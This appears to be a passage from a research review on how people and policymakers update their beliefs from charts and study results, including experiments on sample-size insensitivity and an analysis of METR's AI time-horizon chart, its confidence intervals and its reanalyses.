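In the first, 50 people recruited online estimated the share of women in the technology industry who feel that mental health often affects their work. They gave their best guess and the probability that the true share was no more than a quarter above or below it. The researchers fitted a Beta prior to these two answers. Participants then saw survey results as a grid of small icons and answered again.

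Few individuals came close to the Bayesian benchmark. Twenty-two moved too far toward the survey result, 17 did not move far enough, and nine moved away from it. Only two ended within one percentage point of the correct best guess. But when the researchers pooled everyone's beliefs, the result was nearly Bayesian, with a KL divergence from the benchmark of 0.11, compared with an average of 3.31 for individuals.

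Kim and her co-authors suggest that people approximate Bayes' rule by drawing on a few samples from their own beliefs, which would make each person's answer noisy but the group's average about right. The data fit that account, but also a simpler one in which some people overreact, others underreact, and the errors cancel out.

The second study had 800 participants, two topics and four ways of stating a belief. The survey of women in technology covered 158 people. The new topic was the share of residents with dementia in US assisted-living centres, with data on 750,000 residents. Pooled beliefs were again close to Bayesian for the small survey, but participants remained far too unsure about the large one. The researchers then swapped the sample sizes, giving the technology survey 720,000 people and the dementia data 150. Participants were still too unsure about the large sample, so the topic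 was not the cause.

To express the error in people, the researchers calculated how large a sample a Bayesian would have needed to reach each participant's final belief. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* is worth *a* + *b* observations, so the calculation is a subtraction:

$$n_{\text{perceived}} = (a + b)_{\text{after}} - (a + b)_{\text{before}}$$

The median was 41 for the sample of 158 and 52 for the sample of 750,000. The typical participant treated the larger sample as barely more informative than the smaller one, although it was nearly 5,000 times as large.

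This result mostly concerns the spread of people's beliefs, so it is weaker evidence of underreaction to large samples than it looks. It shows that people who saw the dementia data were underconfident, but it is less clear whether they also underreacted. Their means fell fairly evenly on both sides of the Bayesian means, but that could happen even if everyone moved too little, because people who started too high or too low would stay that way. The researchers themselves think participants gave the large sample too little weight.

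The methods used to measure people's beliefs may also have exaggerated the problem. Under the first study's method, someone whose best guess is 40%, and who is 99% sure that the truth is between 30% and 50%, would be recorded as having a belief worth only about 160 observations. In another method, participants put 100 balls into bins five percentage points wide. The correct posterior for 750,000 people is a small fraction of a point wide, so participants could hardly have expressed that much certainty even if they felt it.

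The third study compared still icons with a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation that showed a new random draw every 0.4 seconds. The displayed share changed noticeably between draws for a sample of 158 people but hardly moved for a sample of 750,000. The study reused 200 participants' answers from the second study and added 600 new participants.

| Median perceived sample size | Still icons | Animation |
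|---|---|---|
| 158 people | 97 | 166 |
| 750,000 people | 216 | 734 |

(The medians for still icons are higher than in the second study, which combined all four ways of asking.)

The animation brought individuals closer to the benchmark, reducing the log of their KL divergence by 0.15 (interval 0.04 to 0.29). This is about a tenth of the 1.54 difference between the large and small samples, but that difference is partly an artefact, because KL divergence magnifies small errors when the Bayesian posterior is narrow. The change in perceived sample size matters more in practice. For a reader with a prior worth 20 observations, treating the large sample as 734 people instead of 216 raises the appropriate updating weight from 0.92 to 0.97, closer to the correct weight of almost exactly 1.

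Asking people for their prior before showing them the data made no reliable difference. This is reassuring about the method, because the questions could have made participants stick to their first answers.

Kim, Walls and colleagues had no text-only group, so their studies can't show directly whether the icons caused the insensitivity to sample size. Readers probably had most of it before they saw the icons, since Kahneman and Tversky's participants expected about the same variation from 10, 100 or 1,000 coin flips without seeing a chart. But the icons didn't help, because each one in the dementia chart stood for 600 residents and the picture didn't show how large the sample was. A different chart can correct some of the error, as the animation did, and a later experiment with 4,800 people tested whether showing readers the Bayesian answer corrects more.

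### Which points readers look at

When people read a scatterplot, where each dot is one observation of two quantities, they usually underestimate how strongly the quantities are related. Irrelevant visual features also affect their answers. *Information sampling and Bayesian belief formation in statistical judgment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 421 people across four experiments. The researchers then gave a Bayesian model only the points that each person had looked at, and it accurately predicted people's judgments, including their mistakes.

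This result challenges the view that people reason badly from data. He and his co-authors argue that people learn optimally from the points they attend to, but go wrong because those points are a biased sample of the chart. If so, better placement or emphasis could correct the error without training in statistics. However, the evidence concerns judgments of correlation from visible dots. A benchmark chart that reduces 4,000 results to one mark shows no individual results to sample, so readers have to work out for themselves what the sample size means.

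*A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgment* (Karduni, Markant and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which participants drew a line for the relationship they expected and a cone around it for their uncertainty, before and after seeing data. One of the charts that displayed uncertainty left people slightly more confident than a plain scatterplot did. That would make their confidence more accurate only if they had been underconfident, and less accurate otherwise.

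Charts can also make readers feel surer without making them more accurate. *UncertaintyVis* (2026) tested software that turns statements such as "one in ten" into charts. Three-quarters of participants rated their preference for the charts at 6 or 7 out of 7, and one said that without a chart there was nothing to check an interpretation against. But participants were about as accurate with the text alone. Evaluators may therefore learn little about how well readers understand a chart by asking whether they like it.

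### Five minutes later

Nearly all these experiments measured beliefs while the chart was on the screen or just after. Participants might have copied what they saw, and their old beliefs could return once the chart was gone. Gupta, Karduni and Wall (2023), in *Belief Decay or Persistence?*, tested this with 101 people and three topics: immigration and crime, social media and depression, and education and income. Participants drew their prior as a line and cone, then saw a scatterplot generated to contradict it. They reported their belief immediately afterward, then again after playing Tetris for five minutes.

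On average, beliefs did not drift back toward the prior, and people with firm priors were no more likely to revert than others. Individual answers did move, but almost 70% stayed within the uncertainty range the participant had drawn five minutes earlier, and about 31% stayed within 0.05 of the first answer on a correlation scale from −1 to 1. Six people moved back toward their prior on all three topics. About four would have done so by chance if each person had been equally likely to move back, move toward the data or stay put on each topic.

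Participants' explanations suggest why some of them moved back toward their prior beliefs. A few had forgotten the data, but more often they had begun to doubt the chart. When the researchers asked afterwards whether someone had manipulated the data, participants answered "likely" or "very likely" in 153 of 303 cases. The data were in fact artificial. A reader who accepts a surprising chart and later decides it is probably fake should move back toward the prior, so such drift is not necessarily a failure of memory.

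Five minutes is also much shorter than the time between reading an evaluation report and deciding whether to release a model. Over several weeks, a decision-maker could forget the interval and remember only the score. Gupta's experiment could not detect such forgetting, so it is not evidence that a chart's effect lasts until the decision.

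## How policymakers and other professionals update on research results

Most participants in the experiments on charts were students or online volunteers who had no decision to make. Officials might read research better because they deal with it at work, or worse because they have programs to defend. A handful of experiments have tested officials, all on ordinary public policy such as cash grants, schools and tax letters.

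### Four hundred people at the development banks

Vivalt and Coville ran the most detailed of these experiments. They surveyed 400 people at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, at the banks' headquarters and by video call. About 85 were policymakers, mostly program officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were split about evenly between researchers and aid agency staff.

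Participants imagined a program, such as cash grants for families who keep their children in school, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. They stated their prior by spreading probability over bins ranging from a 5-point fall in enrollment to a 10-point rise. They then saw bar charts of two new results, which the researchers described as replications. The researchers randomized whether these results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether they came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Finally, participants filled in the bins again.

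Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in their expectations, although they said they knew less about the programs. Their expectations were fairly reasonable on average. In 36 real studies of cash grants, the average effect was 4.4 points, and the policymakers' best guesses were spread out much like the studies' estimates. But each policymaker was more confident in their own guess than that spread justified.

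### Good news and wide intervals

Vivalt and Coville tested for variance neglect and asymmetric optimism. Someone with asymmetric optimism updates more when a result is better than expected than when it is worse than expected by the same amount.

The answers were noisy. Only 55% of participants' *k* values were between 0 and 1, which means that nearly half of the answers moved away from the new results or went past them. Some of this was probably clumsiness with the sliders. Vivalt and Coville therefore ran each test on several subsets of the answers. The table gives the results for people whose beliefs were roughly normal:

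| | Only *k* from 0 to 1 | Only *k* from −0.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra *k* after good news | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.17 (significant) |
| Amount by which *k* fell too little for wide intervals | 0.12 (significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

In other tests, which kept every answer, including extreme ones, good news roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move more than halfway to the new result. The estimate for variance neglect in these tests was insignificant and in the opposite direction. The evidence that professionals neglect precision is therefore weaker than the evidence that they favor good news. Among online workers who took the same survey, however, variance neglect was significant in all three tests.

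The bar charts are unlikely to have caused the asymmetry, because within-the-bar bias would have pulled estimates down and made bad news more persuasive.

Neither bias differed significantly between professions. But the experiment included so few policymakers that it could easily have missed a large difference. In the test limited to *k* values from 0 to 1, policymakers' variance neglect differed from that of online workers by 0.07, with a standard error of 0.14. The online workers' bias was only 0.12, so policymakers might have had no such bias or more than twice as much of it.

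Vivalt and Coville also estimated λ, the amount that a person in effect adds to the variance of the data. The median was about −1, so a typical participant treated a standard error of 2 points as if it were about 1.7. This is evidence of overreaction, but it isn't good evidence of variance neglect, because subtracting a fixed amount from every variance makes *k* more sensitive to precision. Suppose a reader's prior variance is 2. When the data variance rises from 2 to 6, a Bayesian's *k* falls from 0.50 to 0.25. With a λ of −1, it falls further, from 0.67 to 0.29. The direct comparisons of wide and narrow intervals are a better test of variance neglect, and their results are mixed.

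To illustrate the possible combined effect of the biases, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six new studies, about as many as exist on a typical topic in development economics. This person would expect an effect of 4.5 points, about 9% more than the 4.1 points a Bayesian with the same prior would expect. The participant's 95% credible interval would be 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 for the Bayesian. The biases would persist even after nearly 50 studies. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying too heavily on these numbers, which depend on the starting beliefs and on what the studies find.

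Other experiments give less support for asymmetric optimism. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that told Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials the result of a study on early childhood programs. The officials did not respond more to good news than to bad, and they showed no confirmation bias on average, although the estimates were imprecise. About a quarter did not change their beliefs.

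### Sample sizes and the 99% label

Hjort and colleagues found that officials would give up more of an experimental budget to see the results of a larger study, and changed their beliefs more after reading one. Of those who said they preferred large studies, 59% gave statistical precision as a reason. Rough calculations suggest that the officials still reacted less to sample size than Bayesians would have. The researchers couldn't test this properly because they had asked the officials for their best guesses but not how uncertain they were.

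Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, surveyed 2,079 officials in US state and local education agencies. The officials chose between paired hypothetical studies of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Raising the sample from 500 to 2,000 students made officials 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study, and using ten sites instead of one made them 14 points more likely. But they had no clear preference for studies that compared students by lottery over studies that compared students at different schools. Lotteries guard against bias because families who choose charter schools may differ from other families. The officials valued precision and relevance but largely overlooked this bias. Those who scored higher on a test of scientific reasoning were more likely to prefer the lottery studies.

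Vivalt and Coville tested whether the way a report states precision matters. They gave online workers 100 tokens, some of which the workers could spend on seeing a study's result before making a guess for a bonus. The same study appeared with a 95% confidence interval, with the equivalent 99% interval or with a sample size that implied the same precision. Workers offered these average prices:

| | Most precise result | Least precise result |
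|---|---|---|
| Price a Bayesian would pay | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| Shown a 95% interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Shown the equivalent 99% interval | 24.0 | 18.5 |
| Shown the equivalent sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

Workers paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval from the same data at every level of precision, apparently because they read "99%" as a sign of quality. Showing them sample sizes brought their prices closer to the Bayesian ones for both the most and the least precise results. Even then, they paid only 1.8 times as much for the most precise result as for the least precise, when a Bayesian would have paid eight times as much.

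These are prices, so they do not show that sample sizes would also improve people's beliefs. There is reason to doubt it, because Kim, Walls and colleagues' participants treated a sample of 750,000 people as if it were about 50. An AI evaluator who states precision as a sample size should give the effective sample size, because the raw number of tasks can mislead readers when the tasks are related.

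When Vivalt and Coville's professionals estimated a temperature, those who saw a point estimate and a confidence interval updated no more than those who saw the point estimate alone. Participants who also saw the range containing the middle half of the distribution updated more, by about 0.08 in *k*. The researchers did not calculate how much a Bayesian would have updated, so the extra detail may have made people more responsive without making them more accurate.

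### From belief to decision

How accurately officials read an interval does not fully determine how well they act on it. In another part of Vivalt and Coville's survey, 308 participants saw real study results and divided a small sum among cash grants, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. On average, participants gave 36% of the money to cash grants. This share rose by 7.1 percentage points when the results shown were one point better. It fell by 8.4 percentage points when the intervals shown reached 5 points either side of the estimate instead of 2, and the share for further research rose by 5.7 percentage points.

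Wide intervals made participants more cautious with money. A Bayesian would also have responded less to a better estimate when its interval was wide, because an imprecise result is weaker evidence about the program. Vivalt and Coville found no sign that participants did this, though their estimate of the effect is too imprecise to rule it out. Participants may have counted a wide interval against the program but given the estimate the same weight as they would have given a precise one.

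Officials can also have trouble judging how much an effect is worth. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 191 US federal employees for the highest cost at which they would fund various hypothetical programs. The programs differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and whether they changed the final outcome or only a step toward it. Officials would pay only about 2.1 times as much for ten times the total impact. In a similar experiment, members of the public would pay about 1.6 times as much.

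Paying less than ten times as much isn't necessarily a mistake, since an official may value a program for reasons unrelated to the size of its impact. But two simple aids changed the answers:

| How officials saw the programs | Increase in price when impact was ten times larger |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.1 times |
| With the yearly cost per person helped | 3.4 times |
| Two versions side by side | 3.9 times |

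Officials could have calculated the cost per person from the description, which suggests that some of the original insensitivity came from the difficulty of the calculation. Both aids may also have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for, especially the side-by-side display, in which the two programs differed only in impact. Among the public, combining the aids roughly doubled the benefit.

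An AI evaluation report could use similar aids by printing a model's score beside its predecessor's, or by translating a score into the time an attacker would save. Toma and Bell's results make that worth trying, but their study measured how much officials valued an impact stated as certain and did not test whether the aids help people deal with uncertainty.

In a second experiment, Nakajima asked the education officials to predict how much charter schools in one city would raise mathematics scores. On average they expected almost no effect, about 0.03 standard deviations. Some of them then saw researchers' estimate from other cities, 0.25 standard deviations (95% interval 0.16 to 0.34), and moved 35.5% of the way toward it. Officials who saw other policymakers' predictions instead moved 24.8% of the way. Beliefs may also fade before anyone acts on them.

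A movement of 35.5% looks like severe underreaction. A reader whose prior had an SD of 0.2 should have moved about 95% of the way to the estimate, and the officials' stated priors were wider than that on average. To justify moving only 35.5%, such a reader would have to believe that the estimate's error for this city had an SD of about 0.27, which is larger than the effect itself. The measured effect in the city was 0.22, so moving most of the way would have been right.

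Six weeks later, the officials who had seen only the estimate gave it a weight of 7.2%. Another group had also read a short, plain explanation of how lotteries for school places made the comparison fair. The weight they gave the estimate was almost the same as the first group's at first, at 34.3%, but was still 20.2% after six weeks. Nakajima concludes that much of the immediate reaction without an explanation was spurious. A study that measures beliefs only on the day of reading could therefore badly overstate how much a result still affects readers' beliefs when they have to make a decision. Even the officials who had read the explanation did not change the priorities they recommended to their own agencies.

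In Brazil, by contrast, research changed policy. Hjort and colleagues invited a random selection of mayors to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. A mayor's attendance made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending them. The letters are cheap and easy to send, and some mayors may simply have learned that the option existed.

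### Results that disappoint

Officials who accept a disappointing result may still draw the wrong lesson from it. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) tested a common way of promoting US college savings accounts, offering a small deposit to anyone who opens one. They emailed 150,000 people in Illinois. Nobody opened an account without an incentive. One person opened one for $10, 11 for $50 and nine for $100.

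Briscese and List call this a null result, but the $50 probably had an effect that was too small to matter in practice. If the groups were the same size and the money had no effect, the chance that all 11 accounts would fall in the $50 group and none in the group without an incentive would be about 1 in 2,000.

In a study by Briscese and List, 143 state officials who work on savings programs forecast the outcome of a pilot with 7,500 emails before any results were public. Their forecasts were too optimistic. A random half then learned that only four people had opened accounts. These officials lowered their expectations and became less interested in expanding the incentives. They also became less keen on experiments in general, though this finding is less clear because they showed more interest in paying for new evaluations in place of existing activities.

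The officials may have distrusted this particular study, or they may have been put off by testing that can produce unwelcome answers. Briscese and List (2026), in a plan published under the same title, describe an experiment to distinguish these two causes. One group of officials will see a null result, and another will see the same result with an explanation of why the study is reliable. If the explanation makes no difference, distrust of the study is probably not the cause. AI developers face a similar temptation to avoid such testing when they decide how much to spend on tests that could delay a product, but nobody has shown that they react as these officials did.

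### Tests with AI evaluation results

A limited search of the literature found no experiment that showed real AI evaluation results to officials, AI lab staff or forecasters and measured how their beliefs changed. Such an experiment may exist, but any conclusion about decision-makers in AI drawn from the policy experiments is an inference.

The closest evidence is a pilot survey, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which used hypothetical results. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on general topics. Participants estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029, then estimated it again supposing an evaluation had produced a certain result.

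| Median probability of a threefold speed-up | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Taken at face value, the imaginary result multiplied the superforecasters' odds by about 2.5 and left the specialists' almost unchanged. Both groups also said that a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would give them little information, because many of them already expected it by 2027. This is sound Bayesian reasoning, since a nearly certain result can't change a belief much.

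The assumed result on month-long projects brought the groups' forecasts of AI progress close together, but they still disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme outcomes, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the specialists' was above 18%. A gap remained when the groups assumed a threefold speed-up.

With 18 participants, one or two different answers could change these medians a good deal. The survey also measured how people thought they would react to a clear-cut finding. An actual report would give them a score, an interval and a list of limitations, and they might find reasons to doubt it that never came up in the imaginary case. Existing conditional forecasts about biological risk have the same weakness.

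Three other studies measured beliefs about AI before and after people received information, or compared people who had received it with people who had not. None of them used the results of a capability evaluation on professionals:

- In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 members of the public received recommendations from an AI system. Some also received information about how accurate it was. They later judged its accuracy better than the others did but followed its recommendations in much the same way.
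- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts short readings about the risks of AI. Their beliefs did not change significantly.
- In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people who attended an event at Harvard raised their average estimate of the risk by 6 percentage points. Those who knew least about the subject moved most.

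The experts reacted only a little and the novices reacted more, which fits Bayesian updating, because people who already know the arguments should learn less from hearing them again. But nobody can calculate how much a talk or an essay should change someone's mind, so these studies can't show whether either group over- or underreacted. The experiment on AI recommendations is more worrying for evaluators, because it suggests that people can learn how accurate a system is and still not use that knowledge.

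Finding suitable participants for a direct test would be difficult but possible. Briscese and List collected their 143 responses in about a week with no research budget. The think tank IST surveyed the opinions of 111 people of the kind who might act on a dangerous-capability evaluation, as described by Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

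### When a high score is bad news

The policymaker findings about precision should apply best to AI evaluations. Difficulty in reading an interval depends little on whether it describes school enrollment or simulated break-ins, and it appeared among online workers and, less clearly, among professionals. However, Vivalt and Coville's participants had less reason to allow for systematic error than readers of AI evaluations do, because they were dealing with replications of one program.

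Giving less weight to imprecise results can make a decision more or less cautious, depending on the setting. The participants who gave less money to a program with wide intervals were being cautious. But suppose a model scores 40% on a dangerous-capability evaluation and the capability threshold is 50%. For a reader with no prior view, the chance that the true rate is above the threshold is under 1% if the standard error is 4 points and about 16% if it is 10 points, so the less precise result calls for more caution. A reader who discounts it as a poor study, as the participants may have discounted the programs, would dismiss a warning that deserves follow-up.

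Asymmetric optimism is harder to apply to AI evaluations, because everyone in the development experiments presumably wanted children to be in school, whereas readers of an AI evaluation want different results. A high score on a programming test is good news for the company selling the model. But the same company may have to add safeguards or delay a release if the model scores high on a test of biological knowledge, so its managers have reason to hope for a low score. A public health official would also prefer a low score, while a campaigner who has warned about the danger might feel vindicated if the score is high. If they all give too much weight to the results they hoped for, their errors will point in different directions, and an experiment that averages over them could find no bias.

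In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, the better result was always the higher number, so participants may also have been more willing to revise a figure upward, whether or not the news was good. The two explanations imply opposite reactions to a dangerous-capability score, where a high number is bad news. Laboratory managers who favor good news will react too little to a high score, while those who favor higher numbers will react more to a high score than to a low one. Researchers could separate the explanations by telling half of a group of managers that a model succeeded at 30% of the tasks and the other half that it failed at 70%. Both halves would get the same news, so only a preference for higher numbers would make their reactions differ.

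## The METR time-horizon chart and its readers

There are no experiments on how people read AI evaluations, and the fullest public record of their reactions concerns METR's time-horizon chart. The chart plots leading AI models by release date and by time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. The points rise steeply. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

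### From human hours to a curve

METR starts with 228 self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks with no valid human time, METR uses an expert's estimate.

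Each AI model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's human time, and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as *t* rises. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. A model with an *h* of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, which are roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

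METR calculates its 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples task families, tasks within them and attempts at those tasks, then refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It accounts for the choice of tasks and for variation between attempts, but not for errors in the human completion times or in the assumed shape of the curve.

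### Why the intervals widened

For earlier models, the interval ran from about half the estimate to about double. It widened as models approached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The curve is shallow, so a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the horizon. If the model in the example really completes 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon is about 24 hours, and if it completes 40%, its horizon is about six hours.

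Errors of that size are likely with so few long tasks. For a success rate near 50%, a sample of 31 independent tasks has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Repeated attempts at the same tasks reduce this error only a little, because the result is often the same each time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

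The table converts three published intervals into calendar time, assuming that horizons double every four months:

| Estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Width in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3.5 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 3.6 | 15 |

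The first interval covers an 11-fold range, so on that estimate alone, Opus 4.5 could have been anywhere from nearly six months behind its estimated position to eight months ahead of it.

The January estimate came from a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart on February 20, with an interval as wide as the first one for Opus 4.5.

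On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its model. A penalty on steep curves had made the curves too shallow, which inflated the horizons of strong models. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20% and left Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so readers could in effect take the new result only as 16 hours or more.

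The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that needed judgment, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

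### Imprecise points, a steadier trend

The chart usually has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height. The points cover such a large range that even big errors in a few of them barely change the line's slope. Suppose GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Horizons then doubled every 7.0 months between its release and Opus 4.5's if Opus 4.5's horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes, the bottom of its first interval, or every 5.4 months if it was 20 hours 25 minutes, the top. An 11-fold uncertainty about the latest model changes the long-run doubling time by less than a third, even when the calculation uses only two models.

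The same chart can therefore lead some readers to overreact and others to underreact. Readers who treat the newest point as exact may mistake sampling error for a leap or a stall. Others may notice the wide interval around that point, dismiss the whole chart, and so learn too little from the trend.

The recent pace is harder to pin down than the long-run trend. METR's two sets of tasks gave these doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR published them:

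| Models released since | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks | Growth in horizon per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 4.6-fold or 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold or 17-fold |

(The January figure for 2019 onwards uses the original estimates for the oldest models.)

Estimated annual growth varies almost fivefold depending on the starting date and tasks chosen. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, nevertheless treats the faster estimates of AI progress as the most relevant news. The revision gives a reader some reason to expect faster growth, but less than if the same change had come from new models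 on the old tasks.

A precise long-run trend can still be a poor forecast if the pace changes. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. A reader who assumed that horizons double every seven months would have expected eight hours by November 2026, but the press reported a working week, or about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed, but a reader who held to the seven-month figure would still have underreacted to a year and a half of contrary results.

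### What reanalyses have changed

In a March research note, METR (2026) examined how much its own choices affect the results. Replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. The logistic curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails very short tasks. A few such failures flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

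Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research tasks on which it did very well. Errors in the human times may also inflate the horizons, because the tasks that look longest probably include many whose length METR overestimated. One rough correction for this reduced the leading horizons by about 30%, though the analyst couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

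Most of these results stayed inside the published intervals. But most were also lower than the published estimates, so they reflect a systematic error as well as extra noise. A reader could therefore reasonably lower METR's 50% time-horizon estimates for the strongest models of early 2026.

Another correction to the human times raises the horizons instead. METR discards people's failed attempts, although someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. In the November reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, counting such attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Even the largest shift in that analysis, a factor of 2.3, equals about five months of progress if horizons double every four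 months.

If errors in the estimated task lengths grow with task length, they change the slope of the trend line. Suppose horizons appear to rise from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If the tasks listed at 16 hours actually take people eight hours, there were only three doublings, and each took more than five months. This error is possible because METR has few human completion times for its longest tasks. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

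Nguyen and Fithian questioned what a doubling of the time horizon means. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. On METR's tasks, difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach.

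METR's January estimates put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.6 minutes and Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes. Nearly half of the doublings between them fall in the flat stretch, where each doubling took less improvement than it appears to on the chart. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so people cannot tell from a chart's shape alone whether ability itself is growing exponentially.

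Nguyen and Fithian said they were not disputing the exponential growth in horizons. METR's fitting procedure does not use release dates, so it does not build in the exponential trend. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, found that four plausible growth curves fitted the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

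METR has found similar exponential trends in other subjects, though horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A critic replied in *Transformer* that the other benchmarks share METR's weaknesses, including guessed human times and heavy training by AI companies on similar tasks. If so, these trends add less evidence than independent ones would.

### Reactions on the record

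The reactions below are anecdotes and do not measure belief. Nobody asked these readers for a prior before they saw the chart, and people who write about a chart are not a random sample of its readers.

In an essay that METR published, one of the chart's main authors listed the misinterpretations he often sees, many of them about what a time horizon is. A time horizon does not measure how long an AI system can work on its own, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people. A horizon of several hours also does not mean that a manager can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. These mistakes resemble confusing an average with a single case, and narrower confidence intervals would not correct them.

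He also wrote that many people overstate the precision of the estimates. He said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but he thought it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. At four months per doubling, the difference between 10% and 20% is about two weeks of progress.

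News coverage has made both kinds of mistake easier. In February, five days after METR added Opus 4.6, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". In the estimate METR settled on in March, the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval was 5.3 hours, almost exactly the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so readers had good evidence of an improvement but little evidence of its size.

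The November headline about "a week's worth of human work" left out the 50% success rate and the restriction to certain kinds of task. Faisal and Newsroom America both wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was seven months. A reader of either story would have thought the pace had barely changed.

Investors' reactions are harder to document. Nguyen and Fithian presume that the chart persuaded many people of AI's future returns, but offer no market data.

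Online discussions contain apparent examples of both errors. One commenter on the forum post *how to game the metr plot* quoted the first interval for Opus 4.5 and said there wasn't enough data to conclude anything reliably. That is fair about one model's horizon but not about the trend. Another participant pointed out that many other curves also produce exponential growth.

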